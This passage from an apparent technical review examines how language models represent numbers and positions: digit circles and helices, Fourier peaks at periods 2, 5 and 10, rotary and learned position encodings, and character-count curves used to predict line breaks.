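At the equals sign of an addition problem, the hidden state has to represent a number that isn't in the input. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) studied this position in Gemma 2 2B, using three-digit addends with sums below 1,000. Gemma writes one digit at a time, so the next token is the hundreds digit of the answer. In layer 15 of 26, the states for different hundreds digits were mixed together in the plane of greatest variation. By layer 25, they formed separate clusters in a circular layout. In the last layers, a circular probe predicted Gemma's next digit with about 92% accuracy, matching a logistic classifier and a small neural network.

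The layout is weaker evidence for a closed circle than it looks. Both addends in the plotted problems were at least 100, so every sum was at least 200 and the hundreds digits ran only from 2 to 9. Without 0 and 1, the plot can't show whether the arrangement closes. Principal component analysis also often bends an ordered line into an arc. Because the layout appears so close to the output, it may also largely reflect the output vectors of the digit tokens. Comparing the two would test this.

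*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed structure in Qwen3-4B, another model with single-digit tokens. The researchers gave the model 10,000 additions of three ten-digit numbers and examined its final layer as it generated each digit of the answer. Each answer digit is the last digit of the total when the carry from the right is added to the column's sum. In 123 + 392 + 136 = 651, the hundreds column adds up to 5 and receives a carry of 1, so the hundreds digit of the answer is 6.

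The researchers mapped the hidden states to a plane with UMAP, a method that keeps near neighbours together but can distort larger distances. The states formed ten clusters, one for each digit, as expected in the final layer, where the state determines the next token. But within a cluster, the states were also grouped by carry, and states with the same column sum formed a path through neighbouring clusters. For a column sum of 1, the path runs from the digit 1 with no carry to 2 with a carry of 1, then to 3 with a carry of 2.

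The position along such a path follows the amount carried in from the columns to the right, before it is rounded down. For the hundreds column in the example, this amount is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51, and its whole part, 1, is the carry. Most wrong answers lay between clusters and were off by one, as would be expected if the model's estimate of this amount were noisy.

Wen and colleagues describe these paths but don't claim that the digits form a circle. The paths still imply a cyclic order if they have the same form for every column sum. A column sum of 9 gives the digit 9 without an incoming carry and 0 with a carry of 1, so the clusters for 9 and 0 must then be neighbours. This order applies within one column of the answer, and it corresponds to a period of 10 in the answer's value only in the last column.

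### Separate calculations for separate digits

Models could store digits separately and still calculate with whole numbers. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) studied the calculation using additions without carries. For each digit place, they scored every feed-forward neuron by how well its activation distinguished the digit pairs in that place. A neuron that responds similarly to 157 + 431 and 237 + 361, which both have 7 + 1 in the ones place, is a candidate for the group of neurons that handles the ones place.

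They then replaced one group's activations with those from another problem. For example, 347 + 231 is 578, and 261 + 512 is 773. If the ones group's activations come from the second problem, a model that calculates digits separately should answer the first with 573. Llama 3 8B made exactly the intended change in 51% of problems for the ones group, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The rates were 44–54% in OLMo 2 7B and 15–33.5% in Llama 3 70B. All three models write such answers as a single token, so the separation into digits did not come from the tokenizer.

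The separation is only partial, since many interventions failed. The groups were large, covering about 60% of the feed-forward neurons per layer in Llama 3 8B, and the researchers chose the selection threshold that worked best for each group. When the borrowed digits should have produced a carry, the model mostly changed the targeted digit and left the next one unchanged, so it probably computes carries elsewhere. One neuron in the ones group responded to even results, which shows how a feature of period 2 can help determine the last digit.

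In Gemma 2 9B, which has single-digit tokens, the hundreds group instead made up 70–90% of the neurons per layer at the equals sign. A tens group was large in only a few layers, and there was no ones group. This agrees with the finding in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* that a model computes mainly the digits it is about to write. A search for period 10 over the sums at this position could therefore find nothing, even in a single-digit model that adds perfectly.

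### Place value from tokens or from a training loss

With single-digit tokens, a model receives 47 as a 4 followed by a 7. A model with one token for 47 has to learn those digits, unless the training objective or the embedding supplies them. Hong and colleagues compared digit tokens against an added loss in 53-million-parameter models trained on web text with 7% arithmetic. The table shows how much text the models needed to reach 90% accuracy on new sums of two-digit numbers.

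| Number tokens | Without the added loss | With the added loss |
|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers | 205 million | 37–41 million |
| Single digits | 31 million | 20–33 million |

Digit tokens alone made learning 6.6 times faster. Adding the loss made models with whole-number tokens learn almost as fast, but it helped models with digit tokens little, which suggests that digit tokens and the loss supply largely the same information. The 6.6 figure is less certain, because all these runs used one learning rate, which Hong and colleagues had not tuned for models without the loss.

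The added loss is one minus the CKA similarity between the hidden states of numbers and the helix from the fine-tuning experiments, with an extra circle of period 1,000 for numbers up to 999. In the main experiment, addends went up to 999, arithmetic made up only 2% of the tokens, and the loss was applied only between 5% and 40% of the way through training. With the best learning rate used for training with and without the loss, adding it raised the average held-out accuracy over training from 18.4% to 69.9%.

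The researchers also trained models with a shuffled helix, which has the same shape but assigns numbers to the wrong points. At a shared learning rate, the correct helix raised average accuracy by 62.0 points, while the shuffled one lowered it by 1.8. The benefit therefore depends on putting each number in the right place. But the shuffled helix imposes a wrong arrangement, and with 7% arithmetic it lowered accuracy by 23.6 points. The comparison doesn't show how a loss that imposed no particular arrangement would perform.

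Periods 2 and 5 don't seem to be essential. In other runs with addends up to 999, average accuracy was 38.2% without the loss, 88.2% with the helix and 84.9% with one circle per digit. For two-digit numbers, a code with a separate coordinate for each possible tens and ones digit gave 75–85% of the helix's gain. Targets that represented only the number of digits gave no gain. The successful targets all identify the digit in each place.

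More training can partly replace this help. With four times as much text, the tuned versions' scores moved closer together, to 68.7% and 85.1%. The helix is also specific to addition and subtraction, where adding a fixed number rotates each circle by a fixed angle. Multiplication has no such rule. When the researchers fine-tuned an early OLMo 2 7B checkpoint on all three operations, the helix lowered its multiplication accuracy by 11–12 points.

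In another fine-tuning experiment, Hong and colleagues trained an early OLMo 2 7B checkpoint on 7,000 additions of numbers up to 999. The helix loss raised accuracy from 0.6% to 51.0% on new problems with answers of 1,000 or more, but only from 0.9% to 6.3% on those with smaller answers. OLMo 2 splits 1321 into the tokens 132 and 1, which separates the ones digit, but writes 578 as a single token. The model learned a rule for the ones digit that worked for new pairs, while its higher digits were only about as accurate as copying the answer to the most similar training problem. Such an estimate is more often good enough for 132, which needs to be right only to the nearest ten, than for 578, which must be exact.

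### Place value written into the embedding

FoNE (Fourier Number Embedding), the method that Zhou, Fu and colleagues proposed, removes the need to learn number embeddings at all. It calculates each number's vector from its value x, using one circle per digit:

(cos(2πx/T), sin(2πx/T)) for T = 10, 100, 1,000, and so on

The number 347 becomes six coordinates:

| Period T | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
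| 10 | 252° | −0.309 | −0.951 |
| 100 | 169.2° | −0.982 | 0.187 |
| 1,000 | 124.9° | −0.572 | 0.820 |

The first circle gives the last digit, 7. On the second, the candidates 7, 17, …, 97 are 36° apart, so even a rough angle identifies 47. On the third, the candidates 47, 147, …, 947 are also 36° apart, so a rough angle is again enough to identify 347. Each step needs only enough precision to distinguish ten digits. The angles on these circles change smoothly as the number increases, unlike the angle on the tens-digit circle described earlier, which jumps. As a result, 347 and 348 have different angles on all three circles.

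A linear probe fitted to FoNE's coordinates can find a number's last digit but can't distinguish even from odd numbers. Even and odd numbers alternate around the circle of period 10, so both classes have their mean at its centre, and the circles with longer periods don't separate them either. Hong and colleagues' helix avoids this problem by including a separate coordinate for period 2.

FoNE's designers chose its periods, so peaks in its spectrum don't show how ordinary models acquire theirs. FoNE's effect on accuracy also depends on how a model receives the code. Hong and colleagues note that FoNE improves multiplication in models trained mostly from scratch. When they instead used a loss to pull the hidden states of a partly trained OLMo 2 7B towards FoNE's circles, multiplication accuracy fell.

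### Testing peaks without separable classes

The helix and FoNE each supply both readable digits and spectral peaks, so their success doesn't show which property helps. Fu and colleagues' comparison of two fine-tuned models suggested that readable digits help, but those models differed in every layer.

Hong and colleagues followed up this correlation with an intervention, using fine-tuning experiments that changed only the arrangement the added loss favoured. In the version with peaks but no separable remainders, they added noise to the short-period coordinates. The noise contained none of the helix's own waves, so the power at periods 2, 5 and 10 stayed the same. On the coordinate for period 2, even and odd numbers are one unit from the middle on opposite sides. Because the noise was three times as large as the signal, a threshold on that coordinate would classify only about 63% of numbers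 correctly.

This arrangement gave no gain, whereas separability without a fixed shape gave 25–42% of the helix's gain. These results suggest that readable classes help a model learn addition and that peaks alone don't. They are better evidence for this than Fu and colleagues' comparison.

They don't completely isolate separability, because noise also makes the arrangement less regular. Hong and colleagues separately added increasing noise to all the helix coordinates. At the 7B checkpoint with 42 billion tokens, the gain fell steadily from 11.8 points to −6.9 as the target's CKA with the clean helix dropped from 0.95 to 0.29. At the same checkpoint, the target with peaks but no separable remainders had a CKA of 0.51 and a gain of −5.4, both within those ranges. A decisive control would add equally strong noise in directions that leave the remainders separable.

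## What sinusoidal, learned and rotary position encodings can contribute

Position encodings are a weak candidate for the source of periodic number embeddings, because their waves have the wrong periods and the peaks also appear in models that have no position encoding. They are a candidate at all because they resemble FoNE, which turns a number's value into sines and cosines. The original transformer did almost the same with a token's position in the text, and most current language models rotate vectors by angles that grow with that position.

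### How the three schemes work

In a transformer, attention moves information between tokens. At each position, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value from the hidden state. It scores each earlier token by taking the dot product of the current token's query with that token's key, then converts the scores into weights and outputs the weighted sum of the values. This calculation does not depend on the order of the earlier tokens, so if each digit is a separate token, one such layer produces the same output at the 7 in 347 as at the 7 in 437.

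The original transformer of 2017 solves this with a fixed vector for each position. In a model with d dimensions, the vector for position i consists of pairs of coordinates, numbered from j = 0:

sin(i / 10000^(2j/d)), cos(i / 10000^(2j/d))

The periods of these waves range from 2π, or about 6.28 tokens, to 10,000 times that, as *A Length-Extrapolatable Transformer* (2022) notes. The model adds the vector to the token embedding before the first layer. Wang and Chen (2020), in *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?*, write the sum as

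z_i = WE(x_i) + PE(i)

where WE(x_i) is the embedding of the token x_i and PE(i) is the vector for its position.

GPT-2 uses the same sum but learns the position vectors, so the scheme has no built-in period. A second table holds one row for each of the model's 1,024 possible positions, and training adjusts these rows along with the rest of the model.

RoPE adds nothing to the embeddings. It acts inside the attention layers, where it splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates pair m by the angle θ_m times the token's position. Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *LeRoPE*, give the standard angles as

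θ_m = b^(−2m/d), for m = 0, …, d/2 − 1

Here d is the number of dimensions in one attention head (a layer runs several heads in parallel), and b is a constant called the base, typically 10,000. If the query is at position i and the key at position j, the two rotations change the angle between them by θ_m · (i − j). The score therefore depends on the distance r = i − j but not on where in the text the two tokens are. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026), in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, write the contribution of one pair to the score as

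A · cos(θ_m r) + B · sin(θ_m r)

where A and B depend on the contents of the query and key. RoPE leaves the values unrotated, as Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* It influences how much weight a token gets, but it doesn't stamp a position onto the information that attention passes on.

### Periods measured in tokens

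Pair m completes a full turn every 2π/θ_m tokens. A head with 64 dimensions, the size in Fu and colleagues' transformer, has 32 pairs. With a base of 10,000, each pair's period is about 1.33 times that of the previous pair.

| Pair m | Rotation per token | Period in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.3° | 6.28 |
| 1 | 43.0° | 8.38 |
| 2 | 32.2° | 11.17 |
| 3 | 24.2° | 14.90 |
| 4 | 18.1° | 19.87 |
| 8 | 5.7° | 62.8 |
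| 16 | 0.57° | 628 |
| 31 | 0.008° | 47,117 |

None of these periods is 2, 5 or 10, and changing the base would not produce a period of 2 or 5. The exponent for m = 0 is zero, so the fastest pair always turns by 1 radian per token, and no period is shorter than 6.28 tokens. With Llama 3's base of 500,000 and the same head size, the first four periods are 6.28, 9.47, 14.27 and 21.50.

Periods are more closely spaced in larger heads, so some fall near 10 by chance. Gemma 7B has 128 pairs per head, and with a base of 10,000 two of their periods are 9.68 and 10.40. These periods measure distance between tokens in a text, not differences between numbers. A pair with a period of 9.68 gives a token about ten places back almost the same rotation as the current one, whether the two tokens are 347 and 357 or "bus" and "seats".

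### From token positions to number embeddings

Position encodings are a possible cause of the peaks. Transformers with sinusoidal or rotary encodings contain waves before training starts, and these waves affect every training step, so training could leave waves in the number embeddings too. For this to explain the peaks, the encodings must have suitable periods, and some mechanism must turn a wave over positions into a wave over number values.

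The periods don't fit, but a network can create faster waves by multiplying the ones it is given. For example, the cube of cos(t) contains cos(3t), which has a period of 2.09 tokens. If the network used this in place of a wave of period 2, it would be a quarter turn out of step after 11 tokens and fully reversed after 22.

Position encodings also don't directly create periodic number representations. A token's row in the embedding table is the same at every position, and RoPE isn't applied to that table. GPT-2 adds position vectors to the first layer's input, but this doesn't create peaks in the Fourier spectrum over number values if every number is at the same position. The model then adds the same vector p to every number's embedding, which contributes p times the sum of exp(−2πi·kn/N) over all n to the Fourier sum. This is zero for every k from 1 to N − 1, so only the average changes.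 Position could affect the spectrum if the numbers were at different positions, for example in a single prompt that counts upwards, so experiments on hidden states need to keep the position fixed.

RoPE could conceivably contribute to periodic number representations indirectly, through training. In a list such as 1,2,3,4, consecutive numbers can be two tokens apart, so numbers that differ by 10 are 20 tokens apart, close to RoPE's period of 19.87. A model trained on many such lists might come to treat those numbers alike. But a list with a word or a line break between the numbers has a different spacing and would match a different RoPE period. This mixture of spacings seems unlikely to favour periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every model.

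Fu and colleagues used short training windows to study context, but the same experiments also test this route inside a transformer. In a two-token window, tokens are at most one position apart, so RoPE's fastest pair turns by only 57°. In a four-token window, it turns by at most 172°. No RoPE wave can complete a cycle in either window, yet the number embeddings still had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. This is strong evidence that the peaks don't come from the repetition of RoPE's waves.

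The peaks don't require a position encoding. Fu and colleagues list none for Gated DeltaNet, Mamba-2 or their LSTM, which don't need one because they process tokens in order. All three still have the peaks, as do word vectors and raw token counts.

GPT-2 uses learned position vectors and Llama 3 uses RoPE, but their number embeddings peak at the same periods. This suggests that the position encoding does not determine the periods.

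This evidence rules out position encodings as a necessary cause, but it doesn't show whether they make remainders easier or harder to read. Comparing Mamba-2 with the transformer can't settle that, because they differ in much more than RoPE. A more direct test would be to train the same transformer with and without RoPE. This is possible because transformers can work without any position encoding: each token attends only to earlier ones, which gives later layers some information about order.

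### The shape of learned position tables

Learned position vectors can become periodic without a built-in formula. In Wang and Chen's comparison, the similarity between GPT-2's position vectors rose and fell regularly with the distance between positions, as it does for the sinusoidal encoding. The position vectors of BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, did not show this pattern.

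The researchers also used linear regression to predict each of the first 512 positions from its vector. The average error was 1.03 positions for GPT-2, 6.06 for RoBERTa and 34.14 for BERT. They suggest that models with context on both sides, such as BERT and RoBERTa, can rely on nearby tokens and have less need for precise positions than GPT-2, which sees only the preceding text.

Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, examined the geometry behind the periodic similarity. Each position vector in the smallest GPT-2 has 768 coordinates, but three directions account for about 90% of the variance. Along these directions, the positions form a helix that runs from the start of the text to the end. Of nine GPT-2 models, five of which were trained at Stanford, eight had a clear helix. The exception was GPT-2 XL, whose position vectors only loosely resembled one.

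Many more waves matter in the sinusoidal design. With 768 dimensions, the sinusoidal formula produces 384 pairs, and 213 of them complete at least one turn within 1,024 positions. All pairs have the same amplitude, so the variation extends over far more than three directions. GPT-2 concentrates most of its variation in one slow circular motion and a drift along the helix's axis. A wave with a period of ten tokens would turn about 102 times over 1,024 positions. Yedidia's comparison of the number of loops in the models' plots suggests that the helices turn far fewer times.

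Yedidia leaves open why training produces a helix, but readers of the post offered a plausible explanation. Looking back a fixed number of tokens is useful at every position, and if the positions lie on a circle or helix, the model can do this everywhere with the same rotation (plus a shift along the axis for a helix). A straight line would also work, but 1,024 well-separated position vectors on a line would need very different lengths. Gibson (2025) found that the lengths of GPT-2's position vectors vary only moderately after the first 100 positions, and suggests that stable lengths help the model cope with layer normalization, which rescales each hidden state to a standard size.

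The pattern also varies from model to model. Yedidia found more loops, and less regular ones, in the Stanford models than in OpenAI's. Luo and Love (2025), in *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, compared the similarity curves of several families with learned position vectors:

| Models | Training text | Pattern over distance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | web text | clear oscillation |
| OPT 350M | general text | oscillation like GPT-2's |
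| OPT 125M and models above 350M | general text | no such oscillation |
| Galactica 125M and 1.3B | academic papers | oscillation |
| Galactica 6.7B | academic papers | closer to a steady decline |
| CodeParrot 110M | Python code | oscillation unlike that of GPT-2 |

The larger CodeParrot model, with 1.5 billion parameters, showed another pattern. GPT-2 models trained on neuroscience articles showed only a weak decline up to about 450 tokens. Luo and Love conclude that training data and model size both shape the oscillations. They doubt that the oscillations reflect hierarchical structure in the text, because the peaks don't line up across models.

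The peaks in number embeddings stay at periods 2, 5 and 10, while the oscillations in position tables shift or disappear. GPT-2 XL shows this most clearly. Its position table is the least helical of the nine models, yet a probe can read last digits from its number embeddings almost perfectly. In the smallest GPT-2, Yedidia found that token embeddings lie mostly outside the three directions of the position helix, so the model can add a position to a number without obscuring either.

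### Which RoPE frequencies models use

RoPE gives every model the same set of waves, but a pair of coordinates has little effect if the model's query and key values for it are small. A pair's contribution to the attention score can't exceed the product of the lengths of its query and key parts. Barbero and colleagues measured these lengths in Gemma 7B, averaged over ten quotations from Shakespeare. The slowest-rotating pairs had by far the largest lengths. The value vectors, which RoPE doesn't rotate, had no such pattern, so the rotation probably causes the preference for slow pairs. The researchers report consistent results for Llama 3.1 8B.

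A few heads did rely on the fastest pairs, mostly in the first and last layers. These heads attended to a fixed relative position, such as the previous token, almost regardless of what the tokens were. Barbero and colleagues suspect that the slow pairs mainly carry meaning, because they rotate so little that a query and a key still match when the distance between them changes.

Wu and colleagues question the idea that fast pairs are for position and slow pairs are for meaning, since a slow wave still depends on distance. They measured how strongly each pair contributes to the attention scores in Qwen2.5-1.5B. At random initialization, the contributions were nearly equal. After training, they were concentrated in a range of slow pairs, with about the same distribution for general instructions and grade-school mathematics problems. The model doesn't seem to use different pairs for text full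 of numbers, although averaging over heads could hide a few heads that do.

To find out what determines the choice, Wu and colleagues made artificial sequences of 4,096 tokens divided into blocks. Tokens in a block shared a hidden value of +1 or −1, with random noise added to each token. A small attention-only network had to predict the token 16 places back. As the block length increased from 32 to 2,048 tokens, the network shifted to slower pairs. Its average frequency was close to 3.02 radians divided by the block length, a period of about twice that length.

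Their theory predicts almost the same value. It uses 1 − cos(θr) to measure how well a wave separates distance r from distance 0. This value rises until the wave has made half a turn, then falls again. If the relevant information lies at most W tokens back, and the wave must not pass half a turn within that range, the best frequency is π/W, which gives a period of 2W tokens. The result depends on the half-turn requirement, which a model with many pairs could get around by combining pairs, so the block experiment is better evidence. By this account, a wave with a period of ten tokens would suit dependencies that reach five tokens back, but it would not be particularly useful for numbers that differ by ten.

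Karypis and colleagues trained models with 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters that could adjust their RoPE frequencies. The models started with the standard angles and learned one scaling factor for each of the 32 pairs, shared by all layers and heads. The fastest pairs kept nearly their original periods, those in the middle slowed down, and the slowest almost stopped rotating. One pair came to dominate the influence of distance. Its period was about 2.2 times the training length, or roughly 4,500 tokens for models trained on sequences of 2,048. When the researchers doubled and quadrupled the training length, the period grew in proportion.

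Such a wave completes slightly less than half a cycle over the longest distance the model sees. This agrees well with Wu and colleagues' period of 2W if W is the whole training length. The learned frequencies show no bias toward periods of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, but they are weaker evidence about the fast pairs, because each frequency moves in small steps from its starting value and may never reach a distant value that would work better.

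Oka, Saito and colleagues also found, in *Frequency Bands in RoPE*, that several models rely on a particular band of rotary pairs, whose location depends on the base and the training sequence length. This band forms early in pretraining. Switching off the rotation of all pairs slower than the band in a trained model had little effect on performance.

### Rotations that never repeat exactly

If a position encoding had a period of exactly 2, 5 or 10 tokens, a transformer could use it to calculate remainders of positions. *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) examines when RoPE makes this possible, for transformers that accept or reject strings of symbols and calculate with limited numerical precision. If every pair of dimensions that RoPE rotates returns to its starting angle after a whole number of tokens, these transformers can test whether a position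 leaves remainder r after division by m. These remainder tests, combined with tests for whether a symbol occurred earlier, define exactly the class of languages the transformers can recognize.

Standard RoPE doesn't meet this condition, so it doesn't provide exact remainders for texts of every length. Its fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token, and because π is irrational, no whole number of tokens brings it back to exactly where it started. It comes close after 44 tokens, when it is 1° past seven full turns.

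The researchers tested the difference by training small transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and testing them on strings of 41 to 500. One language contains strings made up of an even number of a's, and the other consists of repetitions of "ab". The table shows the best result from 15 runs with different seeds and learning rates. The last column gives the greatest length up to which a model made no errors.

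| Position encoding | Language | Best accuracy | Longest perfect length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | even number of a's | 50% | 41 |
| None | repeated "ab" | 96% | 96 |
| RoPE with exact whole-number periods | even number of a's | 100% | 500 |
| RoPE with exact whole-number periods | repeated "ab" | 100% | 500 |
| Sinusoidal with exact whole-number periods | even number of a's | 50% | 41 |
| Sinusoidal with exact whole-number periods | repeated "ab" | 50% | 44 |

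With standard RoPE, no model generalized perfectly on either language, for any of seven bases that spanned 24 orders of magnitude. In theory, sinusoidal encodings with exact periods can handle the same languages as the periodic version of RoPE, but models trained with these encodings didn't learn those languages, so a suitable period doesn't ensure that training finds a solution.

Jerad and colleagues got exact repetition by storing one full cycle of rotations in a table and looking up each position by its remainder after division by the cycle length. Choosing convenient angles would not have been enough, because rounding errors in the product of angle and position grow as the text gets longer. They point out that an earlier method, which rounds every RoPE period to a whole number, also satisfies their condition. For the 64-dimensional heads above, this rounding would make the first four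 periods 6, 8, 11 and 15 tokens. A period of 6 or 8 is enough to tell odd positions from even ones, but the position of 347 in a text is unrelated to whether 347 is odd.

The same limit applies to counting symbols. Jerad and colleagues prove that even transformers with exactly periodic RoPE can't decide whether a binary string has an even number of 1s for strings of every length. Remainders of positions don't help, because the 1s can be anywhere.

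Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Have the Ability for Periodicity Generalization?*, similarly distinguish repetition along a sequence from rules that repeat in the values. Their RoPE transformers continued sequences that repeat every T steps, but failed when the values doubled with each repetition. To explain the difference, the researchers consider a RoPE wave with a period of four tokens and the rule "remainder after division by 3". The steps from 0 to 1 and from 8 to 9 have the same rotation, but the remainder rises by 1 in the first and falls by 2 in the second, so the rotation alone can't determine the change.

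That is correct, but it shows only that RoPE doesn't supply remainders of values. A transformer can still learn them in its embeddings and feed-forward layers, as the networks trained on modular addition did. Mamba and RWKV, another recurrent architecture, failed in similar ways on Liu and colleagues' harder tests, which combined two repeating sequences. RoPE is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for those failures.

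Liu and colleagues' proof also assumes a wave whose period exactly matches the sequence's, but no wave in standard RoPE has a period of a whole number of tokens. Their transformers may instead have continued the simple sequences by copying the token T positions back.

### Looking back a fixed distance

A head can look back a fixed distance without an exactly periodic wave. To attend to the previous token, it can use a score of C · cos(r − 1), where r is the distance in tokens and C is a positive constant. The score is highest at r = 1, but other tokens can come close:

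| Tokens behind the target | Score as a share of the target's |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.540 |
| 6 | 0.960 |
| 19 | 0.989 |
| 44 | 0.9998 |
| 710 | 0.999999998 |

As the text gets longer, the best competitor's attention score gets closer to the target's, until the model's numerical precision is too low to separate them. This is why Jerad and colleagues can guarantee such lookback only up to a certain length. Trained heads can extend the range by combining dimension pairs. For a competitor 44 tokens behind the target, the second pair in a 64-dimensional head is about a quarter turn out of step, so it adds almost nothing to the competitor's score.

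The experiments fit this account. At six of the seven bases, models with standard RoPE stayed error-free to greater lengths on average than models without a position encoding when checking whether a string ends in "a". The RoPE models did worse at every base when checking whether a string begins with "a", with average error-free lengths between 146.9 and 402.9 symbols, compared with 470.5 without an encoding. Standard RoPE seems to help a model find nearby tokens but make it worse at tasks where the distance shouldn't matter.

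Position encodings could also affect numbers that take several tokens by helping attention heads look back a fixed distance. With single-digit tokens, one head could copy the 4 in 347 to the position of the 7 from one place back, and another could copy the 3 from two places back. RoPE doesn't rotate the value vectors, so the 3 arrives with the same content from either distance, and identifying it as the hundreds digit depends on which head copied it. A position encoding can therefore contribute to how hidden states represent place value, even though it doesn't determine the embedding table.

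Lookback isn't the only mechanism that can make earlier digits readable, since the last three digits of multi-token numbers are also readable in the hidden states of Mamba-2.8B, which has no position encoding. Lookback also doesn't explain why a digit's circle has ten points. The circle has ten points because each place can hold ten different digits, while the distances in 347 are only one and two tokens when each digit is its own token.

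## Where token position and number value meet

The number 347 has the same value anywhere in a text, so a model usually has no reason to connect a number's value with its position. It needs to connect the two when the number is a count of tokens or characters, because it has to work out the count from the text's layout. It also needs to when a number's digits are separate tokens, because only their positions show whether a 4 means four, forty or four hundred.

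### Counting characters in a line

Emails, source code and scanned articles often break their lines at a fixed width. To predict the next break, a model needs the number of characters in the current line, the line width and the length of the next word. The input contains none of these directly, since tokens differ in length and don't come with character counts.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku represents character counts in line-wrapped text. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the model's early hidden states over all tokens with the same character count. Six directions captured 95% of the variance among the 150 averages. In these six dimensions, the averages lie in order of character count along a twisting curve, which looks like a helix in the first three.

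The model uses this curve to predict line breaks. In a line that had reached 42 characters, the researchers replaced the six coordinates with the averages for other character counts, which changed whether the model predicted a break. Removing the six directions substantially worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break.

Token positions help the model count the characters since the last line break, which no position encoding supplies. Several attention heads in the first layer attend to that line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spread their attention over more recent tokens. Together, the heads estimate the character count by multiplying the number of tokens since the break by an average token length of about four characters and correcting for unusually long or short tokens.

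A model needs more than precise token positions to count characters well. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated the line-break experiment with open models and found that GPT-2 XL predicted only 19.7% of line breaks, compared with 63.8% for the much smaller Pythia-410m. T-Tech suspects that a difference in training data explains the gap. A number's last digit can be read almost perfectly from its GPT-2 XL embedding, so a model can have periodic number embeddings and still count characters poorly.

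### Why the curve ripples

A straight line would be simpler, but, as with GPT-2's position vectors, it would need vectors of very different lengths. Giving each count its own direction would take 150 dimensions. A curve in six dimensions is a compromise. As the difference between two counts grows, the similarity of their vectors falls below zero and then rises above it again, a side effect that Gurnee and colleagues call ringing.

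They explain it with a toy model in which the counts lie on a circle, and each count's vector should be similar to its neighbours' vectors and orthogonal to all others. The desired similarity depends only on the distance between counts, so the eigenvectors of the similarity table are waves, as they are for the months of the year. The best approximation in a few dimensions keeps only the waves with the largest eigenvalues.

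For a worked case, take 150 counts and let the desired similarity fall in a straight line from 1 at distance 0 to 0 at distance 15. Five dimensions have room for a constant and for the waves that make one and two turns around the circle, each with a sine and a cosine. The similarity at distance d is then proportional to

15 + 29.0 · cos(2πd/150) + 26.3 · cos(4πd/150).

| Distance between counts | Desired similarity | Similarity in five dimensions |
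|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 | 0 | 0.66 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 45 | 0 | −0.22 |
| 60 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 75 | 0 | 0.17 |

The contributions of all the waves together would cancel at large distances. When the fast waves are missing, the peak is wider and the similarity swings above and below zero.

The researchers also got ripples from a simulation that had no built-in waves and did not involve decimal digits. They confined 100 points to a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others.

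### Ripples and base-ten periods

The spacing of the ripples depends on the range of counts and the number of dimensions. In the worked case, the fastest wave that the approximation keeps has a period of 75. The approximation drops a wave of period 10, which would make fifteen turns, because its eigenvalue is only 0.7, compared with 14.5 for the slowest wave.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, fitted a helix to number values. The numbers 37, 47 and 137 share a point on the helix's circle of period 10. On the character-count curve, by contrast, 37 and 47 are close because they differ by only ten, and 137 is far from both.

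T-Tech measured how fast the count curve turns in the plane of its two main directions. With text wrapped at 150 characters, one full turn took 154.7 characters in Llama 3.1 8B, 154.2 in Qwen3-8B and 155.1 in Gemma 2 9B. This rules out base ten as the source of the curve's main shape. However, T-Tech used only one line width, so the match doesn't show that the period would change with the width. The top three directions together account for 97.1% of the variance among Llama's averages, so a weak wave of period 10 could also remain outside them.

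Both kinds of structure occur in the same model. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examined Llama 3.1 8B on questions such as "What month is four months after June?" and on line breaks. For the month questions, hidden states at layer 18 contained waves of periods 2, 5 and 10 over the sum of the two numbers (6 + 4 in this example, since June is month 6). For line breaks, character counts at layer 5 followed a helix with a single circle.

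The researchers then fine-tuned the model to bring each structure closer to its ideal form, without training on the answers. Accuracy on the months rose from 36.3% to 73.3%, and the average line-break error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. An ideal helix explained 93% of the variance in the character-count coordinates, up from 69%. But when the researchers copied only the improved helix coordinates into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9 characters. The fine-tuning must therefore have changed something else that matters, and the gain isn't evidence that the helix alone determines where the model breaks lines.

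The two structures may also develop differently. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* found that the count curve in a small transformer trained on line breaks emerged fairly abruptly during training, just as the model's predictions became accurate. The peaks in Fu and colleagues' number embeddings grew smoothly, although they studied a larger model and ordinary text.

### A written number as a target length

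To write a ten-word sentence, a model must compare a written number with its current position. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, gave Llama 3.1 70B prompts such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'". From about layer 4, the token "-word" carried information about the requested length. When the researchers replaced the hidden state there with one from a prompt that asked for a shorter sentence, the model became much more likely to produce the final word at the shorter length. This stopped working after layer 18, where three attention heads read the length and respond more strongly as the end approaches.

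To study the geometry, Dunefsky and colleagues used prompts with several random strings of equal length, so the model had to infer the target length. In the three heads, the keys represented the target length and the queries represented the current position. Both lay on similar curves, with ripples like those in Claude. In two of the heads, keys and queries matched best when the position roughly equaled the target, while the third head responded earlier.

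The keys for written lengths resembled those for inferred lengths, and each length in one type of prompt had a single best match in the other. If the keys consisted mainly of waves of period 10, a length of 12 would also match 22 and 32. The heads therefore seem to receive the number mostly as a size, even though the embeddings of number tokens in Llama 3 models also contain last digits. Position and value are both represented here as a smooth count rather than in the periodic format.

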